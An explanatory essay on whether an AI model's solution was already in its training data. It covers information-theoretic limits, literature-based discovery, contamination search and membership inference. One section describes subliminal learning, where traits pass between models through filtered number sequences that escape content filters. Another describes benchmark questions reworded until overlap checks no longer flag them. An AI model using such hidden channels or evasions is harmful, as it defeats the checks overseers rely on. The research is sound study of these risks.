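Two theorems support the idea that computation cannot create information. One is the data-processing inequality. Let W be an unknown fact about the world, X the data that people have collected, and Y anything that a program computes from X, with or without random numbers unrelated to W. Then

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W),

where I(A; B), the mutual information of A and B, is the average number of bits by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other. If W is the outcome of a drug trial that nobody has run, no processing of the existing medical papers can provide more information about that outcome than the papers do. This is a real limit on language models, and more computing power does not remove it.

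The inequality is about uncertain facts, though, and is trivially true for mathematical ones. Standard probability theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1, even if nobody has proved it yet. So if W is the truth of a provable theorem, both sides of the inequality are zero before and after someone finds the proof. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that in Claude Shannon's information theory, the source of mutual information, an object that is not random contains no information.

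The other theorem uses a measure that applies to single objects. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string of symbols x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and stops. A row of ten thousand 1s has low complexity because a one-line loop prints it, while most rows of ten thousand random digits have no description much shorter than a full listing. For a deterministic program f that turns x into f(x),

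K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c.

Here K(f) is the length of the shortest description of f, and c is a constant that depends on the programming language but not on x. The bound rules out a short program that turns a simple input into a long string with no pattern. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains in *In Defense of Kolmogorov Complexity* that a short program can output such a string only by generating it at random.

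For a language model, x can be the training data and f the software that trains and runs the model. The bound then allows any output up to roughly as complex as the whole training corpus, so it rules out no proof short enough for a person to read.

The bound can also be made much tighter without ruling out discovery. A short program can go through every possible string of symbols, shortest first, test each with a proof checker, and stop at the first valid proof of a given statement. Because the program is short, the bound implies that the proof it finds is only slightly more complex than the statement. In that sense, the shortest proof of the Riemann Hypothesis contains hardly more information than the hypothesis. But the program would be useless in practice, because an alphabet of a hundred characters gives 10²⁰⁰⁰ strings of a thousand characters. Neither theorem accounts for computation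 time.

### Factors and axioms

Factoring shows the difference that time makes. The primes 1,009 and 1,013 multiply to 1,022,117. Someone who has only the product can try dividing it by 2, 3, 5 and so on through the primes, and will succeed at the 169th attempt. Every whole number above 1 has exactly one prime factorisation, so the product fixes the factors. In Shannon's terms,

H(P, Q | N) = 0,

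where N is the product, P and Q are its smaller and larger prime factors, and H(A | B) is the average uncertainty about A, in bits, that remains for someone who knows B. The factors add no information to the product.

The equation is just as true when each prime has 300 digits. A computer can multiply two such primes in a fraction of a second, but dividing the product by one prime after another would take more than 10²⁹⁶ divisions. Faster methods exist, but no published method could factor a well-chosen number of this size in a feasible time on ordinary computers, and nobody has proved that no such method exists. In *Computation and Civilization* (2013), IBM physicist Charles Bennett uses the phrase "the irony of inscrutability" for this kind of situation, in which people have information but cannot use it because their computing abilities are limited.

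If a web page in the training data contains the product of two large primes, the page implies the factors. A model that output those factors would still give its users something they could not get by reading the page.

A theorem is related to its axioms as an answer is to data that imply it. The standard axioms of set theory, which mathematicians settled on by the 1920s, already implied Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s. If that means the proof was "in" the axioms all along, then it was also in any corpus that includes them, but only trivially. By the same standard, Wiles added nothing either, so the objection doesn't distinguish an AI system from a human mathematician.

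### How a deduction can inform

In the 1970s the Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka called a more general form of this problem the scandal of deduction. On a common account, a statement informs people by ruling out possibilities. The conclusion of a valid deduction is true in every possibility the premises allow, so it rules out nothing new and should be uninformative. Hintikka answered by distinguishing depth information, which deduction never increases, from surface information, which it can increase. Even on his account, deductions in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if", remained uninformative.

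In *The enduring scandal of deduction*, D'Agostino and Floridi (2008) argue that the idea that premises already contain the information in any conclusion they imply conflicts with what we know about computation. No program can determine whether the conclusion follows for every argument in first-order logic, which adds "all" and "some" to propositional logic. Programs can do this for propositional logic, but probably none of them is fast on every argument. It is odd to say that someone who knows the premises already has information that no feasible procedure could extract from them.

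D'Agostino and Floridi instead propose a scale based on virtual information, meaning assumptions that a reasoner makes temporarily and that the premises do not supply. "A or B" and "not A" give B directly. "A or B", "if A then C" and "if B then C" together give C, but the reasoner has to consider separately the cases where A is true and where A is false. The more of these assumptions a deduction nests inside one another, the deeper it is. A program can decide all the arguments up to any fixed depth in time that grows as a power of their length. The power is two at depth zero, and greater depths need more time. *Semantic Information and the Trivialization of Logic* (2013) describes deduction on this view as informative but non-empirical, meaning that a reasoner can learn from it without observing anything.

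On this scale, a conclusion can be more or less latent in the data. A conclusion at depth zero is nearly as accessible as the premises themselves, while one at a great depth may be too hard to derive. But the scale covers only propositional logic, and most research mathematics needs more than that.

### Measures that count the cost of computing

One of the more general measures that computer scientists have developed is Bennett's logical depth. In *Complexity in the Universe*, Bennett describes a deep object as one that contains internal evidence of a long computation. His essay *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012) gives a more exact definition, in which an object is d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that computes it in fewer than d steps is at least s bits longer than necessary.

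Random digits are shallow because a program that lists them is fast and about as short as any program that produces them. The second million digits of π also look random, but a short program can compute them. That program is slow, and the fast program that lists the digits is far longer. The digits may therefore be deep, although nobody has proved it.

Bennett showed that a fast deterministic process cannot turn a shallow object into a deep one. A long computation can therefore add depth even when it adds almost no bits. He also calls an object y deep relative to x if all the nearly shortest programs for computing y from x are slow. If x is the training documents and y is a solution, the depth of y relative to x is close to what people want to know when they ask whether the solution was "already there". But depth is very hard to measure, because proving that an object is deep takes exponential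 effort and nobody can prove that one is shallow.

Usable information measures what a particular observer can do with data. Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of an opponent's encrypted messages, which have high mutual information with the opponent's plans but are no help to someone who cannot decrypt them. They define the usable information that X holds about Y as

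I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

V is the set of prediction methods available to the observer. H_V(Y) is the lowest average value of −log p(Y) that any method in V achieves without seeing X, where p(Y) is the probability the method gave to the correct answer. H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average when the method sees X. The usable information X holds about Y is H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X). If V includes every possible function, this difference equals Shannon's mutual information. If V includes only fast methods, and factoring is as hard as it appears, a 600-digit product holds little usable information about its prime factors.

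Decrypting a message increases its usable information. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this does not violate the data-processing inequality, because the computation only makes existing information easier to use. By this measure, a model can give people knowledge they could not have obtained from the documents themselves.

The measure works for a random supply of questions but not for a single famous one. If V includes a method that simply prints the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, there is no uncertainty about the proof with or without the data, so the usable information is zero. In a related criticism, Finzi and colleagues say the measure limits how long a prediction method may run but ignores how long it takes to find one.

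Their own measure, epiplexity, sets one time limit T for both. Among all programs P that can compute probabilities for a dataset X within the limit, they choose the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the length of the program in bits and the second term is the average number of bits needed to specify the data with its help. The length of the chosen program is the epiplexity, or the amount of structure that an observer with this much computing power can extract. The second term measures what still looks random to that observer.

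To test the idea, they used cellular automata, rows of cells that are each on or off and that change step by step. Each cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its two neighbours, which allows 256 possible rules. The researchers ran three of these rules for 48 steps on random rows of 64 cells, and trained language models to predict the final row from the first:

- Under rule 15, the model learned to predict the result almost at once, and there was little structure to extract.
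- Under rule 30, it made no progress, because the result looked random to it.
- Under rule 54, its predictions kept improving slowly, and the estimated epiplexity was high.

The rules are equally short, and the researchers ran them for the same number of steps. By the Kolmogorov bound, none of them adds more than a few bits of information to the starting rows. Yet running rule 54 produced a substantial amount for an observer with limited computing power to learn. AlphaZero is a more familiar example. The rules of chess and the training algorithm are short, but the trained network takes up megabytes.

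Another experiment by Finzi and colleagues comes closer to producing a new method. A simple program generated sequences of symbols from a table of probabilities, and the model received each sequence with only part of the table. To predict the sequence well, the model had to estimate the missing probabilities from the symbols it had already seen. It was as accurate as a predictor that does this, although the generating program had the full table and never estimated anything. So a learner can acquire a procedure that wasn't used to produce its data.

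Epiplexity describes whole datasets, though, and researchers can only estimate it by training networks. It measures how much structure a dataset has, whether or not that structure is useful. It also depends on what the learner already has. According to *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), a follow-up that applies the idea to markets, the epiplexity of simulated data can collapse if the learner also receives the simulator's code.

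### What sampling, experiments and verifiers add

The objection has so far treated a fixed set of documents as a model's only input, but models also draw random numbers when they generate text. Under the Kolmogorov bound, these numbers count as extra input, so an output can contain bits that came from no document. In practice, software usually computes the numbers deterministically from a short seed, so they add little complexity, although no feasible test is likely to reveal this. Random numbers hold no information about mathematics, but they help by making the model try different approaches.

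A verifier then picks out the attempts that work. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, selecting it supplies log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, of information beyond what the model's probabilities provided. If one in a million succeeds, selecting it supplies about 20 bits. In mathematics, logic already determines every verdict, so although the verifier adds no information by Shannon's measure, it adds a good deal for a model that would need a lot of computation to work out the verdicts itself. Training on those verdicts can store the result in the model's weights.

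Experiments add information even by Shannon's measure. The result of a new measurement is not computed from the old documents, so the data-processing inequality does not limit what it can add to them. An AI system that proposes a laboratory test and then receives the result has information that its training data could not have supplied. The same is true when a user supplies a decisive hint, but then the new information came from a person.

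### Fish oil and Raynaud's disease

A medical case from 1986 shows how an idea can be latent in published work without anyone having stated it. Don Swanson was a mathematician and information scientist with no medical training, according to *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*. He looked at research on Raynaud's disease, in which blood flow to the fingers and toes drops sharply, usually in the cold. *EpiphaNet*, a paper about software for finding such connections, sets out the steps:

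1. A few reports on Raynaud's patients mentioned that their blood was unusually viscous and their red blood cells less flexible than normal.
2. Separate research on blood, with no mention of Raynaud's in the titles, showed that dietary fish oil made blood less viscous and red cells more flexible.
3. Fish oil might therefore help people with Raynaud's disease.

*A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* adds another link, which is that the patients had high platelet clumping and a fatty acid in fish oil reduces it. Swanson called such cases "undiscovered public knowledge". Each of the two groups of researchers had published half of the argument, but nobody had put the halves together because the groups did not read each other's work. Swanson found a similar connection between magnesium and migraine.

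The papers made the hypothesis plausible without proving it. Viscous blood might have been a result of the disease and not a cause, in which case thinning it would not help. A language model trained on those papers could have proposed the hypothesis, but it could not have determined from them whether fish oil works, because that required a clinical trial.

The argument is short, but Swanson had to find it among many others of the same form. When *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* ranked everything connected to Raynaud's, fish oil came 1,025th by number of shared links and 1,512th by mutual information. Swanson had not searched in this way, so these ranks do not measure how hard it was for him to find the argument. Using only records from before 1986, *Enhancing the accuracy of knowledge discovery* filtered the connections, which raised fish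 oil only from 128th to 45th.

### How much credit a short derivation deserves

A sceptic can accept all this and still argue that an AI system that connects two papers has mainly read more than any person could. On this view, the remaining step is trivial once the papers are side by side, and calling it a discovery exaggerates what the system did.

Bennett gives a sharper example. Suppose a solution in binary is 1011 and a random string of the same length is 0110. A third string, with a 1 wherever the first two differ and a 0 wherever they agree, is 1101. Neither 0110 nor 1101 alone gives any information about the solution, but applying the same rule to them recovers it. If the two strings were in separate documents, a search of either document alone would find no trace of the solution, yet few people would call it a mathematical discovery if a system combined them.

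The system would still have to find the right two documents. A million documents form about 500 billion pairs, and most arguments look easy once someone has picked out the premises. A fair estimate of the difficulty therefore has to include the search for the premises as well as the steps that join them. It also has to account for any help from the user, because naming both papers in the prompt removes most of the difficulty.

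The sceptic is right that an easy combination deserves less credit than a long derivation, but it may still be a solution that no document stated. Swanson's hypothesis was new to the world, however easy it was to follow, so it fits the grade of absence in which the parts are present but nobody has joined them. A company that cited such a result as evidence of deep mathematical reasoning would be claiming more than the result shows.

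Bennett's relative depth suggests a principled way to draw the line. A solution counts as effectively present if someone could find it from the documents and the question with little work. Nobody can calculate this directly, but researchers could approximate it by giving the documents to capable solvers who have not seen the answer and recording how long they take and which hints they need. A quick success would show that the solution took little work to find, but a failure would be weaker evidence that it required a lot, because a better solver might have succeeded. The cut-off, whether a day of a specialist's time or a year, would be a convention, and a new method could later shorten a long derivation.

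Famous open problems have already had a rough version of this test, because many specialists knew the question, had access to the literature, and still failed to find the answer. They would probably have noticed an answer that was a short step from papers in their own field, but they could more easily have missed one that required combining papers from distant fields, like the one Swanson found. Anyone who claims that a solution was implicit in the data, in more than the trivial sense, should therefore be able to name the passages and show how someone could have got from them to the answer.

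## Can the training data be searched for a solution?

Finding the passage that contains a solution proves that the solution was in a model's training data. Proving that no such passage exists is harder. It requires access to the data, a way to recognise the solution in any wording, and some account of information that can be inferred from the data but isn't written there.

### What developers disclose

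The developers of the leading models do not publish their training data, but two laws now require them to describe it. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using a template from the European Commission. California requires a summary of the datasets behind generative AI systems offered in the state. Neither law requires developers to release the data itself.

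OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all of the company's systems together in a few paragraphs. It lists public data, data from partners, material from users and human trainers, and synthetic data generated by AI models. The total is trillions of tokens, and OpenAI has been collecting data since about 2018. The summary does not name any dataset, website or publisher. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* adds that the company does not intentionally collect pages from behind paywalls, and that it removes duplicates and filters out some material, such as hate speech.

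Suppose a mathematician wants to know whether the data included a proof from a 1980s German journal. She cannot tell from these pages whether the journal's publisher was a partner, whether OpenAI collected a free scan from a website, or whether a filter removed it. Even a list of every website would not tell her, because developers may not collect every page of a site or keep every page they collect. The list also would not cover what users typed into a chatbot.

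OpenAI could search its own data and report the result. Outsiders would then have to trust the company and its search method, and the usual method misses a lot.

### Matching words

That method looks for shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. One problem in GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics questions, begins "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day". With n = 3, this opening contains five n-grams:

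- Janet's ducks lay
- ducks lay 16
- lay 16 eggs
- 16 eggs per
- eggs per day

*Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives a reworded version that begins "Janet's ducks produce 16 eggs each day". It shares none of the five. In both versions Janet eats three eggs, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each, so she earns (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 = $18 a day. Training on the reworded problem would give a model everything it needed for the original, but the longest run of words the two full texts share is four words.

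To check whether test questions were in the training data, OpenAI searched for shared runs of 13 words for GPT-3 and 50 characters for GPT-4. Both checks would miss a problem that had been reworded enough to leave no shared run that long. Searching for shorter runs would catch more reworded problems but also produce more false alarms, since phrases like "for her friends" appear in many documents. Long runs can produce false alarms too. Yang and colleagues found two different algebra questions that matched because both offered the same true-or-false options in the same order.

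Researchers tested a search for shared 10-grams on exam questions in three subjects, and it found none of the reworded questions or Chinese translations. This was partly by design, because the researchers had a language model reword each question until an overlap check no longer flagged it. The reworded questions were still close enough to the originals to teach a model the answers. After training on reworded GSM-8K questions, a version of Meta's Llama 2 scored 95.3% on the originals, up from 28.7%.

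### Exact search through trillions of tokens

Some developers do publish their training data, and for those models exact search is now fast. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, describe a search engine built on a suffix array, which works like an alphabetical index of every position in a text. For the word "banana", the program takes the text from each letter to the end, which gives banana, anana, nana, ana, na and a. Sorted, these become

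a, ana, anana, banana, na, nana.

Everything that begins with "an" is now in one block. To find a phrase, the program looks at the middle of the list, discards the half that cannot contain it, and repeats. About 40 steps are enough for 1.4 trillion tokens. An index of that many tokens takes up 10 terabytes and takes about two days to build. The engine can then count a phrase's occurrences in less than 20 milliseconds. The researchers indexed open collections totaling 5 trillion tokens.

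Anyone can search these collections for a phrase that a closed model produced. A match shows that the phrase was public, which makes it more likely that the model trained on it. Finding no match is only weak evidence that the model didn't train on the phrase, because it may have trained on other documents.

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) applies the same technique to OLMo, a family of models whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the data from every stage of training. The data for one of these models contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. OLMoTrace finds the longest passages in the model's answer that also appear word for word in the data, keeps those with the least common wording, and displays the documents that contain them. This takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical answer.

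In one example, the model correctly solved a counting problem from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. OLMoTrace searched the training data and found one line of the solution, which calculates that there are 210 ways to choose four things from ten. Many problems need that line, so the match does not show that the data contained the whole solution. The researchers also warn that a matching document did not necessarily cause the output.

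Small changes can defeat exact search. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on programs whose variables and functions had been renamed. OLMoTrace worked well on fragments of seven tokens. On fragments longer than 15 tokens, it scored roughly 30 to 45 percentage points below another method on how highly it ranked the true source, because every new name interrupts the matching text. A proof that uses m where the source used n would cause the same difficulty.

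### Searching by meaning

A search by meaning uses an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes for a passage, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, define the novelty of an output y as its distance from the closest passage d in the training corpus C:

min over d in C of (1 − cos(φ(y), φ(d))).

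Here φ(y) is the embedding of y, and the cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. The researchers applied this to SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small language models with public pretraining data, in three stages:

1. They cut the corpus into passages of 512 tokens, computed an embedding for each, and retrieved the 100 passages closest to each output.
2. They divided the output into pieces of 50 to 500 tokens, and a slower, more precise program compared each piece with those passages.
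3. They divided the resulting similarity scores by the typical score of comparable text that people had written and that was not in the corpus.

The third stage is necessary because any two texts on the same subject resemble each other somewhat. A score above 1 means the output is closer to the corpus than new human writing usually is. The work took about 8,000 GPU hours, but later studies can reuse the index.

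The models' text was closer to the corpus when they wrote without a prompt than when they continued a human document. Correct answers to mathematics problems were closer to the corpus than correct answers to general questions. Models scored as more novel after developers trained them further to follow instructions.

These scores are weak evidence about any particular solution. One problem asked how long a car takes to cover 480 miles at half of 60 miles an hour. Two versions of SmolLM2 gave the same two-step calculation, 60/2 = 30 and 480/30 = 16, in nearly the same words, but their scores were 1.31 and 0.73. In another example, a model asked about its family replied that it was an AI, and scored 0.522. That reply looked novel because the model had learned it in the later training, which the index did not cover. Davydov and colleagues say that the scores are relative measures and not evidence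 of where an output came from.

Translation also makes the search harder. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, one embedding network found most of the reworded English questions but almost none of the Chinese translations. A multilingual network found the translations but missed most of the reworded history questions. The most reliable method was to retrieve similar passages and have a strong language model compare each with the question.

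Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, 2026) applied this two-step method to the training data of Olmo 3, a later model in the OLMo family. They looked for training examples that would teach a model to solve a given test problem, however different the wording. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic programming exercises, and for 76% of problems from the programming competition site CodeForces. The CodeForces figure is probably too low, because they searched all of the data used after pretraining but only 1% of the pretraining data. None of the standard filters they tried would have removed more than 6.5% of the matches.

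The closest candidate by embedding was a true match for only 28% of the CodeForces problems, and the researchers had to check up to 100 candidates from each dataset to find matches for 76%. The language model that checked the candidates also missed about 30% of the CodeForces pairs that people had labelled "subsets", a looser match than two equivalent problems.

A miss rate makes it possible to say how much a failed search is worth. Suppose that a solution is as likely as not to be in the data, and that the search would miss it 30% of the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance that the solution is there falls from 50% to

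(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5) ≈ 23%.

This evidence is useful but far from conclusive. Nobody knows how often searches miss research proofs that are in the training data, and the rate could be much higher than for programming exercises. Researchers could estimate it by adding reworded and translated proofs to an index and counting how many a search finds.

### Text that models complete after its removal

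The most direct way to test whether a model needed a document is to remove it from the training data and retrain the model. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, did this with models of up to 2.8 billion weights. They trained each model on 33.6 billion tokens of web text, gave it the first 25 tokens of its training documents, and recorded every time it produced the next 25 exactly. The model with 1.6 billion weights completed about 150,000 passages of 50 tokens this way. They then removed these passages from the data and trained a new model from scratch.

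The result depended on what counted as the same passage. The researchers tested a definition under which a passage is in the training data if the two share at least one n-gram, a run of n consecutive tokens. With n = 50, they removed only exact copies, and the new models could still complete up to 40% of the passages word for word. With n = 5, they removed any stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with a passage, and the models could still complete about 1%.

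Every passage in a random sample of the surviving passages had a near-copy in the original data. Under the strictest filter, the survivors were increasingly simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which repeats the exact-removal experiment on an OLMo model, notes that many of the memorised passages were software licences and other standard text. Such text tends to exist in many slightly different copies, which would explain why removing one wording had so little effect.

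Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues found no sign of creative generalisation in these cases, so the cases are not evidence that models discover things. They do show that a text with no verbatim copy in the training data is absent only in a very weak sense. A model can also output an exact text that its data never contained verbatim, if the text follows a simple enough pattern.

The researchers then hid texts on purpose. They took a recent post about language models, made up to 2,000 copies, and replaced tokens in each copy with random ones. If the text is 1 2 3 4 5 6, one copy might keep 1, 3, 4 and 6, while another keeps 2, 3 and 5. No copy contains the whole text, but the copies together determine it. Even with about half the tokens replaced, a model with only half a billion weights learned to reproduce the post exactly. An n-gram search of this data would find no copy of the post.

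### A preference for owls, in lists of numbers

In all these cases, a careful reader could have recognised the source once it was in front of them. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues discovered an effect, which they called subliminal learning, in which even that is impossible. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, describe the main experiment:

1. A language model, the teacher, receives an instruction to love owls and then generates sequences of numbers.
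2. A filter removes any output that refers to the trait.
3. Another copy of the model, the student, trains on the numbers without ever receiving the instruction.
4. When asked about its favourite animal, the student now shows the same preference for owls.

Blank and colleagues' explanation is that the instruction shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it produces. Training the student to produce similar numbers shifts its activity in nearly the same direction, which also affects what it outputs about animals. When the researchers removed this direction from the teacher's activity while it generated the numbers, almost none of the preference transferred.

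The signal may be as simple as how often each number appears, which someone reading a single sequence would not see. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) counted the numbers that came first in a teacher's outputs, then built new sequences by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. These sequences produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in Pythia, a family of small models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models.

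The effect has conditions, some of which are in dispute:

- *Related models.* Cloud and colleagues found it only when the teacher and student started from the same weights. Their theory is that training on a teacher's outputs moves such a student's weights towards the teacher's. Tang and colleagues have since found transfer between models with different starting weights, training data and designs, but it was much weaker. When both were the same Pythia model, 97% of students showed the preference more strongly than every control, typically by 35 percentage points. Between Pythia and OLMo, 14% did, typically by 2.5 points.
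- *A suitable trait.* Blank and colleagues found that a preference transferred only if adding the corresponding shift directly to the model's activity also produced it. Preferences for raccoons and giraffes failed both tests in one model.
- *The training method.* Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect depended on how many weights a common shortcut called LoRA allowed to change, and disappeared when training adjusted all of them. Tang and colleagues did find it with all the weights trained, in a small Pythia model.
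- *A similar prompt.* Nief and colleagues trained a student on numbers from a teacher that loved wolves. At one setting, it named wolves in 50% of its answers if the prompt began with the same standard text as in training, but in 13% without that text.

Data other than numbers can also carry traits. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, a 2026 paper on which traits spill over into others, also tested random tokens, chemical symbols, worked mathematics problems and Python code.

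These experiments transmitted preferences, such as a liking for owls, not solutions. Picking one animal out of thirty takes about five bits of information, while a page of proof takes thousands even after compression. Anyone who claims that a whole solution passed from one model to another in this way would need to demonstrate it. A sceptic could more plausibly suggest that a model might inherit a tendency to try a certain method first, although none of these experiments tested that. So far, the experiments show that filtering documents by their apparent subject does not remove everything a model can learn from them.

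### Sources that reach a model through an earlier one

An idea could also reach a model in a simpler way, through synthetic data. Suppose an earlier model trained on an obscure paper, a developer used that model to write exercises, and a later model trained on the exercises. The later model's data would not include the paper but might include its main idea. OpenAI says it increasingly uses synthetic data in some of its training.

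CodeAlpaca is a set of 20,000 programming instructions and answers that an OpenAI model generated. Yang and colleagues found that it contained reworded versions of 21 of the 164 problems in HumanEval, OpenAI's own programming test. The model may have learned these problems from its training data. But they are so elementary (one asks for the sum of the numbers from 1 to n) that it could also have produced them independently, and nobody can tell which without seeing that data. If a model-generated exercise contained a distinctive research argument, that would be much stronger evidence that the argument came from the model's training data.

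A search of the later model's data could still find such an exercise, because it is a text. Some training leaves no text to find. In distillation, a developer trains a student to match the probabilities that a teacher gives to each possible next token. In one experiment, Tang and colleagues had the student write its own continuations of ordinary documents, after screening out words related to the target animal. The teacher supplied only next-token probabilities at each position, yet the student still acquired the teacher's preference for that animal. The effect fell sharply when the researchers excluded animal names from the probabilities. Much of the information was therefore in the probabilities for those names, which a collection of training documents would not include. Reinforcement learning poses a similar problem, because a published list of its tasks would not include the model's attempts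 or the rewards they received.

### What a complete open corpus can settle

If a search of the complete training corpus finds the solution, then the solution was in the training data. Researchers can read the passage, date it and trace its author. To investigate whether the model used the passage, they can delete it and all its near-copies, then train the model again. If the new model still solves the problem, the passage was not necessary. For the largest models, though, repeating the training for one disputed proof would be extremely expensive.

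A search that finds nothing rules out some kinds of match more reliably than others. A suffix array can rule out a verbatim copy within seconds. Specialists would have to read the few hundred closest passages, in several languages, to show that a paraphrase or translation is unlikely. Even then, they could easily miss an equivalent result from another field.

A solution whose parts are in separate documents, like Swanson's fish-oil hypothesis, is even harder to find because no single document resembles it. Researchers would have to split the solution into steps and search for each one. Finding every step would show only that the parts were in the training data.

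Even a complete corpus may not be enough if an earlier model wrote some of it, because the search would then have to extend to that model's data. Publishing data also does not mean that anyone has checked them properly. Olmo 3's developers had filtered known test questions out of its training data, but Spiesberger and colleagues still found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the logic puzzles in one test that the developers used to report results. The developers have since corrected this, which they could do because outsiders could examine the data. No outsider can run the same check on the closed models behind the disputed proofs. The remaining option is to test the model itself, for example through membership inference, which estimates from a model's behaviour whether it was trained on a given text.

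## Can the model reveal what it was trained on?

Training a model on a text usually raises the probability that the model gives to it. Membership inference uses that probability to infer whether the text was in the training data. Security researchers developed the method to study leaks of private records. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) tried it on models built with commercial services from Google and Amazon, including one trained on hospital discharge records. The method appeals to people who study closed models because it does not require access to the training data.

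### From a loss to a verdict

The simplest test uses the same loss that training reduces, averaged over the T tokens of a text x:

ℓ(x) = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).

The examiner chooses a threshold τ and flags x as training data if ℓ(x) < τ. The test's true positive rate is the share of training texts that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of other texts that it flags. Raising τ increases both rates.

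Suppose that a mathematician suspects a model of having copied a proof from an old paper, and that 1% of papers like it are in the training data. Her test has a true positive rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 1%. Of 10,000 such papers, 100 are in the data, and the test flags 10 of them. It also flags 99 of the other 9,900. The probability that a flagged paper was in the training data is therefore

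10 / (10 + 99) ≈ 9%.

She would learn even less from a negative result. Because the test misses nine out of ten training texts, a negative result would lower the probability only from 1% to 0.9%. If half of such papers were in the data, a positive result would raise the probability to 91%, but a negative one would lower it only to 48%.

Another weakness of the raw loss is that some texts are easy to predict whether or not a model has seen them. Most later tests try to correct for this. Some subtract the loss of a second model, called the reference model, on the same text. Others divide the loss by the text's compressed size, compare it with the loss on slightly altered versions of the text, or look only at the text's least probable tokens.

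Researchers use the AUC to compare tests without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a test ranks a random training text above a random text from outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

### Results close to guessing

In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) ran five of these tests on Pythia models, which have public training data and up to 12 billion weights. No test reached an AUC of 0.6 on Wikipedia articles, research papers or mathematics exercises. Computer code was the only type of text they tried on which any test did.

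Researchers give two main reasons why it is hard to tell from a model whether a particular text was in its training data. First, developers train large models on a huge number of documents and usually go through them only about once, so a single document leaves little trace. Second, texts inside and outside the training data share a lot of wording. In Wikipedia articles and research papers that were kept out of the training data, more than 30% of seven-word sequences, on average, also appeared in it.

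Small changes in wording make the tests worse still. The researchers set one test's threshold so that it flagged 10% of texts from outside the training data. They replaced 5% of the tokens in some training texts with tokens of similar meaning. The test flagged only 4% of the altered research papers and 8% of the altered Wikipedia articles. So an examiner who tests a proof written in her own words could easily get a negative result even if the training data contain almost the same text.

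An earlier study, *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022), reported the opposite error, with such tests often flagging examples that resemble a training example but were not in the data themselves. That would be a serious problem in a lawsuit about one particular record, but it would matter less for a disputed solution, since a near-copy in the data would also be a prior source.

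Some published tests had seemed to work much better. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) showed that the comparisons behind those results were flawed. One widely used dataset, WikiMIA, consists of Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and pages about events from 2023 onwards. Das and colleagues trained a simple program to tell the two groups apart by their vocabulary, without using any language model. At a false positive rate of 5%, it identified 94.7% of the older pages, while the best published test, which did use a language model, identified 43.2%. Looking only for dates in the text identified 52.3%. Programs of this kind beat the published tests on all eight datasets the researchers examined.

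A mathematician who compared old papers with ones written after a model's training cutoff would have the same problem. The model might predict the old papers better because its training data covered the notation and topics of their time, even if the data didn't include those papers.

*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a fair way to compare texts a model has trained on with texts it hasn't. Developers shuffle their documents before training, so a copy of the model saved partway through has trained on a random selection of them. The texts used before and after that point therefore differ only by chance, and programs that looked only at the texts could not tell the two groups apart. None of the six membership tests did significantly better than guessing on Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. This result may not hold for the leading models, which are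 far larger, because Duan and colleagues found that the tests tend to work slightly better as models grow. The comparison also requires saved copies of the model and the exact order of its training data, which few developers release.

The best results come from a test that needs much more computation. The examiner trains many reference models, some with the text in question and some without it, then checks which group the model under investigation resembles more closely. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models and used 128 reference models for each test. On models that had gone once through the recommended amount of data for their size, the AUC stayed below 0.7, and for the largest, with about a billion weights, it was 0.553. A smaller model trained once on only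 about a seventh of the recommended data gave an AUC of 0.753. Repeating the data also made detection easier, raising one model's AUC from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten.

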